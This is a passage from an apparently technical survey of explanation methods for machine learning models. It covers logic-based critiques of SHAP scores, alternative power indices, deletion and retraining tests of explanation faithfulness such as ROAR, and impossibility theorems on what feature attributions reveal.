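A more direct attack comes from researchers who use formal logic to explain models. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate it with a model of two features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is (1, 1), with output 1. While x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, but changing x₁ to 0 changes the output. A person looking at the table would say x₁ decides this prediction and x₂ does not affect it.

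All four inputs are equally common, so the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal agree, and no altered input is unrealistic. The average output is 3/4 with nothing known, 1 when x₁ is known, 5/4 when x₂ is known, and 1 when both are. The contributions in the two possible orders are then:

| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 1 − 3/4 = +1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂ first | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = +1/2 |
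| Average (SHAP score) | 0 | +1/4 |

The contributions of x₁ cancel, so the decisive feature scores 0 and the other one scores 0.25.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) generalize this example in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*. In their version, the output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, 1 − 6α at (0, 0), and 1 + 2α at (0, 1). For any nonzero α, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores α. The table above uses α = 1/4, but with α = 100 the score of x₂ would be 100, even though changing x₂ would still not affect the prediction. Because the value function is an average, outputs at inputs far from the case can change the scores by any amount. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model with the same defect, so the defect doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

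### Sufficient features and corrected scores

The critics instead define relevance using sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if every input that matches the case on those features gets the same output. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the example, {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

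The critics first blamed Shapley's averaging. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) suggested leaving some sets of features out of the average. By the following year, the same group had traced the problem to the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The same arithmetic is used to measure power in a voting body, where a winning coalition corresponds to a sufficient set. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) also makes this comparison.

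For numerical outputs, the definition requires the user to choose a tolerance, which is how far apart two outputs can be and still count as the same. At (1, 1), changing x₁ alone moves the output by 0.5. With any tolerance below 0.5, the corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but with a tolerance of exactly 0.5, each feature is sufficient by itself and both score 0.5. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets the tolerance at 0.5 and still treats x₂ as irrelevant, which contradicts its own formula. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by requiring equal outputs.

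Corrected scores also discard information. For both x₁·x₂ and max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), each feature scores 0.5, although the first model outputs 1 only when both features are 1 and the second does so when either is. The scores have no sign, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Because sufficiency covers every possible input, one unrealistic combination of values can make a feature relevant. Suppose the two features always match in the real data. The model x₁ then gets corrected scores of 1 and 0 and the product gets 0.5 and 0.5, even though both models give the same output on every real record.

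Computing the corrected scores exactly is harder than computing ordinary SHAP scores. For certain restricted Boolean circuits, ordinary SHAP scores have fast exact algorithms, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm is unlikely. The group's software, nuSHAP, therefore makes two approximations. It draws random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time in each order, and records which one makes the set sufficient. It also tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, by checking whether any row with a different output matches the case on all the features in the set. With m features and n rows, each test takes at most m × n comparisons.

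Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on eleven datasets. On handwritten digits, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per case and SHAP took 281, though SHAP was faster on several of the smaller tables. They also measured how far the two methods' top five features overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to nearly 1 for the same order. Their finding of "essentially no correlation" fits the digits, where the average overlap was 0, but not the iris flower data, where it was 0.84 and random rankings of the four features would give about 0.4.

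The result for the digits is also hard to interpret. The corrected scores of the 784 pixels add up to 1, so they average about 0.0013, less than the error of 0.0015 that the researchers allowed. Pixels with similar scores could therefore appear in almost any order. Low overlap shows that the two methods measure different things, but it doesn't show which one a user should prefer. Both methods used the altered inputs that SHAP had generated, so nuSHAP's results also depend on unrealistic inputs.

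*Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes a repair that needs less computation. The user replaces the model with a function that outputs 1 when the prediction matches the one to be explained and 0 when it doesn't, then runs SHAP as usual. In the two-feature example this function equals x₁, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. The researchers tried the method on all 112 inputs to six small decision trees from the group's earlier critiques. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version did so for none. The method isn't guaranteed to prevent this fault, because other models with outputs of 0 and 1 are known to produce it.

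### What the counterexample refutes

One defence of SHAP scores is that SHAP scores and relevance measure importance differently, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) report this defence in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* and reply that it would "mystify" them if the scores had any meaning that did not mislead people.

But the scores in the example do have a clear meaning. Someone who doesn't know x₁ and learns that x₂ is 1 should raise her estimate of the output from 0.75 to 1.25. Someone who already knows that x₁ is 1 learns nothing more about the output from x₂. SHAP averages these two contributions, 0.5 and 0, and gets 0.25. For x₁, it averages a rise of 0.25 and a fall of 0.25 and gets 0. SHAP correctly measures average contribution here, which is different from sufficiency.

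But people who ask about a prediction rarely want this average. They know all the features of the case and want to know which ones the prediction depends on. Huang and Marques-Silva make a stronger argument about how researchers have described the scores. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who pioneered this use of Shapley values, as writing in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Changing x₂ can't alter the prediction at (1, 1), so most readers would say it has no influence there, yet it scores 0.25.

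The null-player axiom is narrower. It gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set, but x₂ does add something when x₁ is unknown. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) prove a similar result for models: a feature that doesn't affect the output on any input scores zero when missing values come from reference inputs. The counterexample is consistent with both results, and neither implies that a feature with a score of zero has no effect.

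The example therefore refutes two common ways of reading a SHAP chart. A feature with a score of zero can still affect the prediction, and changing a feature with a higher score isn't necessarily more likely to change the prediction. Although the critics designed the example for this purpose, one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no features, but leave open how common these functions are among trained models. The group's demand that researchers reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that use SHAP goes further than this evidence. A reassessment makes sense where a conclusion depends on one of the two mistaken readings. A user can also check a particular case by changing the top-ranked feature and the ones that scored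 near zero and looking at the output.

### Reporting interactions separately

The proof of Shapley's theorem suggests another reply, which is to report the pieces of v without dividing them. This is a functional decomposition: it splits the output into a constant, an effect for each feature alone, and an interaction for each larger set. For the counterexample it gives

1 = 3/4 (average output) + 1/4 (x₁ alone) + 1/2 (x₂ alone) − 1/2 (x₁ and x₂ jointly).

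The Shapley value gives each feature half of the interaction, −1/4, which cancels the effect of x₁. Leaving the interaction undivided shows that x₁ has an effect and that the two features interact strongly.

The decomposition can also tell apart models that SHAP can't. In the earlier dataset where x₁ and x₂ always match, marginal SHAP gives each feature 0.25 for both x₁·x₂ and max(x₁, x₂). For the product, the pieces are 0 for each feature alone and +0.5 for the pair, because neither feature raises the output without the other. For the maximum, the pieces are +0.5 for each feature alone and −0.5 for the pair, because the second feature adds nothing once the first is known.

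However, the number of pieces doubles with every added feature. With 20 features, a user could stop at the 190 pairs, but would miss any effect that involves three or more features. For the product of three features at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, the single features and pairs all have effects of 0, and the triple's effect is the whole output. The pieces also depend on the value function. With baseline 0 instead of the average over all inputs, the counterexample decomposes into −1/2, 3/2, 2 and −2.

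### Other power indices

Game theorists have devised other formulas for measuring a player's influence, known as power indices. In August 2026 Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, published a guide to using them for explanations. Applied to the counterexample, with missing values averaged as in SHAP, three of them give these scores:

| Index | What it averages | x₁ | x₂ |
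|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Contributions over all orders | 0 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf | Contributions over all sets, equally weighted | 0 | 1/4 |
| Leave-one-out | Only the contribution when all other features are known | −1/4 | 0 |

Switching to the Banzhaf value doesn't help, because with two features it always equals the Shapley value. Leave-one-out, the summary that occlusion uses, identifies the decisive feature here because it measures each feature's effect only when all the others are known. But it has occlusion's problem with duplicate features, so it can't be a general replacement.

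The Owen value is useful when features come in natural groups, but the user has to know the groups in advance. It applies Shapley's formula twice, first to divide the credit between the groups and then to divide each group's share among its members. This solves the problem of the copied feature. If B and its copy C form a group, A keeps its original 0.375, and B and C get 0.1875 each.

A user can also score whole groups as single features, as Aas and colleagues propose. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings are not comparable, and that a group may score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. A third kind of index measures how much the output changes, on average, as the number of known features grows, regardless of which features they are. In the counterexample, the first known feature raises the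 expected output by 3/8 and the second lowers it by 1/8. An auditor could use such figures to see how much evidence a system typically needs before its output settles, but not to identify which evidence it needs.

Several of these alternatives have uniqueness theorems too. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) presents three ways to turn minimal sufficient sets into scores, two based on power indices and one on a measure of causal strength. It proves that each is the only method that satisfies its own list of axioms. A uniqueness theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer a method until the user has decided which axioms matter for the task.

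### Confidence intervals for SHAP

Another weakness is that users report SHAP scores without any measure of uncertainty. Users often summarize a feature's importance over a whole dataset by averaging the absolute values of its SHAP scores. In the counterexample, this average is 0.25 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so the zero at (1, 1) doesn't carry over to the whole dataset. Another summary averages the squared scores. Whitehouse and colleagues developed confidence intervals for both averages.

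Their intervals describe the real relationship between the features and the outcome, not one trained model. An analyst has to estimate that relationship from data, and errors in the estimate bias the average. A naive calculation would be valid only if the estimate improved with more data faster than flexible methods allow. Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated relationship and one for errors in the estimated SHAP scores. Averaging the absolute SHAP scores needs a further step, because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero where the usual theory does not apply. They replace the corner with a smooth curve that they make sharper as the amount of data grows.

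These intervals show how precisely the data determine a SHAP average, which helps in deciding whether one feature really outranks another. They don't address the objection that the average may be the wrong quantity to report. Their guarantee also requires that mixing the values of two real records always produces a possible record. When two features always match, as in the three-model example, mixed records such as (1, 0) never occur, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

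## Testing an explanation by deleting features

When LIME and SHAP rank the features of a case differently, the user rarely has a correct ranking to compare them with. The usual substitute is a deletion test, in which the user removes the highest-scoring features, runs the model again and measures how far the output falls. If the ranking is right, removing those features should lower the output more than removing others would.

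DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes the main variants of the deletion test in its catalogue of evaluation methods. A tester can remove a set number of features at once, or remove them step by step and plot the model's output as a curve. Deleting the features that the explanation ranks highest first shows whether the model needs them, while starting with the lowest-ranked shows whether the top features are enough by themselves. The tester can then compare the area under each curve with the area for a random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran such a test on SHAP's explanations of sales forecasts for 30 series. Deleting inputs in SHAP's order made the forecasts worse much faster than deleting them at random.

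### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures that are now common. Let R be the features that an explanation selects, such as its top three. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output falls when R is removed. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, which means that R alone nearly preserves the output.

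Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. When every feature equals 1 and removal sets it to 0, infidelity is

the average of (sum of the removed features' scores − fall in the output)².

The tester chooses which removals to average over, and a lower average is better. In the general version, the tester can change features by any amount and multiplies each score by the size of the change.

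The model f = 0.6·max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃ has an output of 1 at (1, 1, 1), with baseline 0. It could describe a review with two interchangeable words of praise and a third word that adds to them. An explanation that selects only x₁ has a sufficiency of 0.4, because x₁ alone gives an output of 0.6. Its comprehensiveness is 0, because x₂ keeps the maximum at 1 when x₁ is deleted. An explanation that selects only x₃ has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4. So x₁ is the better choice by sufficiency, where lower is better, and x₃ by comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

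Infidelity can also favour either occlusion or Shapley values. For this model, occlusion scores the three features 0, 0 and 0.4, while their Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Features removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by occlusion | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| x₃ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
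| x₂ and x₃ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Occlusion has an infidelity of 0 when the tester removes single features and 0.12 when the tester removes pairs. The Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.06 in both cases.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the disagreement comes from the measures testing different claims rather than from measurement error. They sort eight published measures into three groups. The first group tests whether the scores predict changes in the output, the second whether the prediction depends on the top features, and the third whether the top features are enough to support the prediction. An explanation usually comes without a statement of which claim it makes, so the tester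 has to decide from its intended use.

### When the test copies the method

The table illustrates a general result that Yeh and colleagues proved. With a matching baseline, occlusion minimises infidelity when the test removes one feature at a time, while Shapley values minimise it when the test removes subsets of features, weighted as in SHAP's regression. A tester can therefore make either method score better by choosing how to remove features.

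Other tests also overlap with the methods they evaluate. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit on deletion tests, because both measure the same effect. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), the M⁴ benchmark's creators acknowledged that LIME works much like one of their metrics, which may skew the comparison. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers check whether the scores add up to the change in output, a test that SHAP passes by definition.

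Shanklin and colleagues give an example from lending. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing notices that tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. It picks the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved reference applicant. Among notices of the same length, this choice always gets the best possible result on one correlation test, so passing that test would be no evidence that the procedure picks the right reasons.

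Deletion tests also use unrealistic inputs, so the output may fall because the altered input is strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the classes.

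If deleting random features almost destroys the model's output, deleting them in a ranked order can't reduce it much further. This is probably why LIME's ranking and a random one scored about the same in Jain and colleagues' deletion test on a ResNet. A bad explanation can also score well. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a bizarrely wrong heat map that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics.

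Burger's fidelity measure avoids altered inputs by using real nearby records, but it tests the surrogate's predictions and not its ranking of the features.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate lost information from strangeness. It has four steps:

1. Train a model and use the explanation method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
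2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the method found the informative pixels.

The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The test ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. When the model was not retrained after features were removed, its accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When it was retrained, its accuracy did not fall until all the useless features were gone.

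They then tested 18 methods on three photo collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did worse than random deletion at every level. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random deletion. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

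The 18 methods behind these 2018 results all use gradients. Hooker and colleagues did not test occlusion, LIME or SHAP, and they warned that their results don't represent other methods. The results are still often cited against explanation methods in general.

### What a retrained model can learn

The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues also raised, is that the explanation describes the original model, not the retrained one. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every record and the model returns x₁. An explanation that gives all the credit to x₁ is correct. But when ROAR removes x₁, the new model learns to use x₂, accuracy stays at 100%, and the correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues reply that testing several levels of removal will reveal the redundancy, because accuracy will drop sharply once both copies are gone. That drop is evidence about the data, but the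 correct explanation of the original model still fails the test. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR more as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new model can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. The bird-shaped holes in Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs give a similar cue. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a later test called ROAD addresses this problem and fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model.

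Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR and ROAD both give better scores to blurry heat maps. They blurred each map without consulting the image or the model, so the blurring could not add information about how the model works, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Blurring seems to help because it causes whole regions to be deleted. On photographs of birds, the retrained network was 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle covering half of the image was deleted. This effect may also partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues had observed that these methods remove whole objects.

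A small example from Song and colleagues shows how the test can go wrong even without images. The label always equals x₁, while x₂ is an unrelated coin flip. An explanation ranks x₁ or x₂ first, depending on which one the model uses. Replacing this explanation with a fixed ranking that puts x₁ first improves the ROAR result, because ROAR then always removes the only feature that predicts the label, even though the fixed ranking contains no information about the model.

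### Why ROAR contradicts the theory

Integrated gradients did worse than random, which is surprising because the method has a firm theoretical basis. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces much of the problem to negative scores. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores, which often lie on the object, remain until the end.

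For example, suppose a dog's ears raise the logit for "dog" by 1 and the logit for "wolf" by 2. If the two classes were otherwise equally likely, the ears lower the probability of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.27. They get a negative score for "dog" even though they are evidence of a dog. ROAR leaves them in the picture, so the new network can learn to recognise dogs by them.

Cai and colleagues propose several fixes. One deletes features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Another keeps the top features, deletes the rest and retrains, so high accuracy indicates a good explanation. The fastest, KAFT-C, keeps the top features and retrains only the model's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

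One study compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three small image datasets. With 90% of the pixels deleted, all three methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels under ROAR (remove and retrain). When the researchers kept the top-ranked pixels instead, integrated gradients did best on every dataset, as theory predicts.

Keeping features only partly solves the problem of duplicates. In the example with two equal features, an explanation that lists x₁ now passes, because a new model can predict perfectly from x₁. But an explanation that lists x₂ also passes, even though the original model doesn't use x₂. KAFT-C is better here, since the frozen layers may not pass x₂ on to the last layer.

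The evidence for these repairs is also partly circular. Cai and colleagues judge a test by whether it ranks the methods as theory predicts, and they fill the deleted pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients use. They defend this choice because scores have no meaning apart from the baseline. The defense is reasonable, but sharing the baseline gives integrated gradients an advantage over methods without one. KAFT-C can also contradict the theory, which is more convincing evidence. On a Swin transformer, integrated gradients did hardly better than random.

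### Searching for the best score

Hase and colleagues train models on altered inputs from the start, so they don't need a separate model for the test. They also compared LIME with a direct search for the words that give the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

The comparison covered six text datasets, with 500 test cases from each. Every method could run the classifier about 1,000 times per explanation. The simplest search drew random sets of words, scored each one and kept the best. The table gives average sufficiency in percentage points (lower is better) for the five datasets in the main comparison.

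| Dataset | LIME, ordinary model | Random search, ordinary model | LIME, model trained on altered inputs | Random search, model trained on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 | −1.5 | 27.1 | 15.4 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 | −17.1 | −14.9 | −12.7 |
| FEVER | −0.2 | −1.5 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 | −7.4 | −5.9 | −6.0 |

Random search beat LIME in nine of the ten comparisons, but only the two gaps on SNLI are large, and several others are within the margin of error. LIME won seven of the ten comparisons on comprehensiveness. The best method overall was a local search that starts from ten random sets of words and keeps any small change that improves the result.

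These searches optimise the measure used to evaluate them, while LIME fits a surrogate to many altered inputs. Their success therefore shows that a good sufficiency score is easy to obtain without any theory of what the model does, not that LIME misdescribes the model. Many of the scores are negative, which means the classifier was more confident when given only a few words than when given the whole text. Feng and colleagues had found the same behaviour when they reduced questions to nonsense.

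Training on altered inputs changed the scores a lot. For random search, sufficiency on SNLI became 17 points worse, and comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the inputs are unfamiliar to it. They warn that better explanation scores are not a reason to prefer a model trained without altered inputs.

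Some methods now train directly on the test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to draw heat maps that keep the model's output high when only the top pixels remain. As the title indicates, the maps are good explanations only if the test measures what the user wants to know. A high score on the same test adds little evidence that they are, so the paper's checks with other measures are more informative.

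### Testing local slopes

A deletion test can reject a correct explanation if the explanation describes something other than the effect of deletion. For example, the gradient of f = 3x₁ + x₂ is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which correctly describes how the output changes when either feature rises slightly. At (−1, 2), with baseline 0, a deletion test removes x₁ first by changing it from −1 to 0. The output rises from −1 to 2 instead of falling, so the gradient looks wrong.

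*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports this bias on loan records and images of skin lesions. For linear models, the gradient did only slightly better than random scores under ordinary deletion, while SHAP and integrated gradients, which compare the case with a baseline, scored higher. The paper's new metric also accounts for the direction of each change. If a feature has a positive score and deletion happens to raise its value, a rise in the output counts in the explanation's favour.

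With this metric, the gradient of a linear model did much better than the other methods, and on the loan records SHAP often did worse than random scores. Both rankings are valid because SHAP explains a difference from the baseline, while the gradient measures the local slope, and each does well on the test that matches it.

The infidelity metric can also test local slopes if the tester makes small random changes to the input, but the results are noisy. With few runs of the model, the noise made it hard to tell the explanation methods apart, so Iselborn and colleagues used 640 runs per image. Their own metric uses no random sampling, needs 40 runs and was typically about ten times faster.

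It is less certain that the new metric can replace infidelity. The two metrics broadly agreed when the researchers compared methods other than LIME, but they tended to rank 729 settings of LIME in opposite orders on a neural network trained on the loan records. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to infidelity's noise and narrow range, which is plausible but unproven. The new metric also works less well on images, where each step changes many pixels at once. It still replaces features with average values, so unrealistic inputs remain a problem.

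### Planting the answer

A tester can avoid some of these problems by building a case with a known answer, as Hooker and colleagues did with their four informative features. But the known answer has to cover which features the model uses, not just which ones generated the data. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 genes, their Lasso ignored some of those genes, so an explanation that recovered all 40 would have misdescribed the Lasso even though it matched the simulation.

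Medical images raise the same difficulty. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, point out that a classifier can diagnose scans accurately without relying mainly on the tumour. A heat map that covers the tumour may therefore not show what the classifier used. To check an explanation against a known answer about the model, a tester can write the model's formula by hand, or add a mark to some images and confirm that adding or removing it changes the output.

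Results can still depend on the kind of edit. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP identified the affected features inside a model, using 100 pairs of inputs that differed by a known edit. SHAP's ROC-AUC was 0.792 for edits that inserted content but only 0.520 for edits that removed it, where guessing gives 0.5. A benchmark with only insertions would have made SHAP look reliable. Iselborn and colleagues add that nobody knows how far results on artificial data apply to real data.

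### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Suitable test | Sign of a misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction depends on the top features | Comprehensiveness, compared with random deletion | Random deletion lowers the output almost as much |
| The top features are enough for the prediction | Sufficiency, compared with random sets | The model is more confident with those features alone than with the whole input |
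| The scores predict the size of a change | Infidelity, for the removals that matter to the user | The better method changes with the number of features removed |
| A small rise in a feature raises the output | Infidelity with small changes, or the directed metric | The gradient of a linear model does poorly |
| The top features hold the dataset's information about the label | ROAR or one of its variants | Blurring the heat map improves the result |
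| The method can find a known cause | A planted feature | Changing the planted feature doesn't change the model's output |

In image tests, the random deletions should match the explanation's deletions in both shape and size, since deleting a random rectangle does far more damage than deleting scattered pixels. The tester should also repeat the test with a second replacement for the deleted pixels, such as blur instead of grey. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) presents its results as valid only for its own way of altering images, because every choice of alterations adds its own bias. If the ranking of two methods reverses when the replacement changes, the test gives no reason to prefer either one.

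## Deciding what an explanation allows you to conclude

Even a SHAP score that is exact and passes a suitable test measures only how much a feature contributes, on average, to the gap between this output and the usual one. Readers often want to know something else, such as whether a higher income would have lowered an applicant's risk score. Two groups of researchers have proved that, for flexible models, you can't answer such questions from SHAP scores alone.

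### Inferring local behaviour from a score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency: the scores add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over some reference data. Linearity, as the proof uses it, concerns additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature:

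f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

For such a model, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's own function. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Together, the properties leave only one possible score for feature j in an additive model:

score of feature j = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ over the reference data.

This formula does not include the slope of gⱼ near the case. For example, we can compare four models of a single feature whose reference values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, explaining each model's output at 5. Each output is linear in the feature from 4 to 6. Outside that range, it moves to a constant level, which it reaches at 3 on one side and 7 on the other.

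| Model | Output at 4, 5 and 6 | Output below 3 and above 7 | Average output | Score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.29 | +0.21 |
| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.29 | +0.21 |
| C | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | −0.28 |
| D | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.78 | −0.28 |

Models A and B get the same score although one rises at 5 and the other falls. Models A and C behave identically between 4 and 6 but get scores of opposite sign.

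Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone sees only the score and has to say whether the output rises with the feature near the case. The sensitivity of her rule is the probability that she says "rises" when it does, and the specificity is the probability that she says "doesn't rise" when it doesn't, each measured on the model that is hardest for her rule. If she says "rises" with probability p on seeing +0.21, she is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. Therefore

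specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

SHAP can do no better than guessing, in the sense that someone who ignores the score and tosses a biased coin can reach the same limit.

The general proof extends the trick in the table by keeping a model's behaviour near the case and changing the model farther away until the method produces the required scores. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the case can then have identical scores. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to allow these changes. It also requires reference data that extend beyond the neighbourhood of the case, because otherwise the changes would not affect the average. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the same paper, neural networks easily meet the flexibility condition.

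This worst-case result shows that anyone who infers a slope from a score is also assuming something about the model's shape. That assumption is sometimes justified. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by the distance of the feature's value from its average gives the exact slope, provided the distance isn't zero. The result doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads people about the models developers actually train, which may be smoother than A to D.

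The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP, which lacks the linearity property because it can credit one feature for the effect of a correlated one. It also doesn't cover LIME, whose scores need not add up to the change in output. LIME is still unreliable for judging slopes, because the slope it estimates can change sign with the width of its neighbourhood.

The theorem proved by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a reader can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and it would hold even if all such methods gave identical scores. Later accounts sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that it proves no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But marginal SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity.

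### When an explanation narrows down the model

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask the broader question of whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone does not. They represent what the user already knows as a class of possible models. After seeing the prediction, the user discards every model that gives the case a different output, and after seeing the explanation, she also discards every model that would get a different explanation. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some combination of outputs that the prediction alone allowed.

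For decision trees of unlimited depth, marginal SHAP is never informative in this sense. The proof uses the fact that, apart from the model's overall average, SHAP scores depend only on inputs that share at least one value with the case being explained. If an applicant earns 41,237.50 and owes 9,018.20, and both columns are continuous, a random sample of other applicants will contain nobody with either exact figure. A deep enough tree can put each sampled applicant in a tiny leaf that excludes both figures, and give that leaf any output. Other leaves that exclude the two figures can restore the overall average, so the predictions for the sample can be anything without changing the SHAP scores.

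Limiting the tree's depth changes the result. A tree with at most three questions on any path has at most eight leaves, and so at most eight different outputs. Once the case and the sampled inputs use all eight leaves, no spare leaves remain for adjusting the SHAP scores, so the scores rule out some sets of predictions. The simplest example is a tree with a single question, such as whether income exceeds 30,000. A nonzero score for income shows that the question is about income, so no other column affects any applicant's prediction.

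Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for unlimited trees, because tiny leaves can exclude the exact values of a thousand applicants as easily as those of one.

This result uses a strict standard, which counts only the models that a user can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from probabilities to future work. Ordinary predictions are no better by this standard. If a tree may be arbitrarily deep, knowing its outputs for a thousand applicants rules out no outputs for the next thousand. The theorem is therefore better read as a limit on what anyone can infer without assumptions than as a fault peculiar to SHAP. The standard is lenient in another respect, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region. Günther and colleagues therefore call the standard necessary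 but far from sufficient for a useful explanation.

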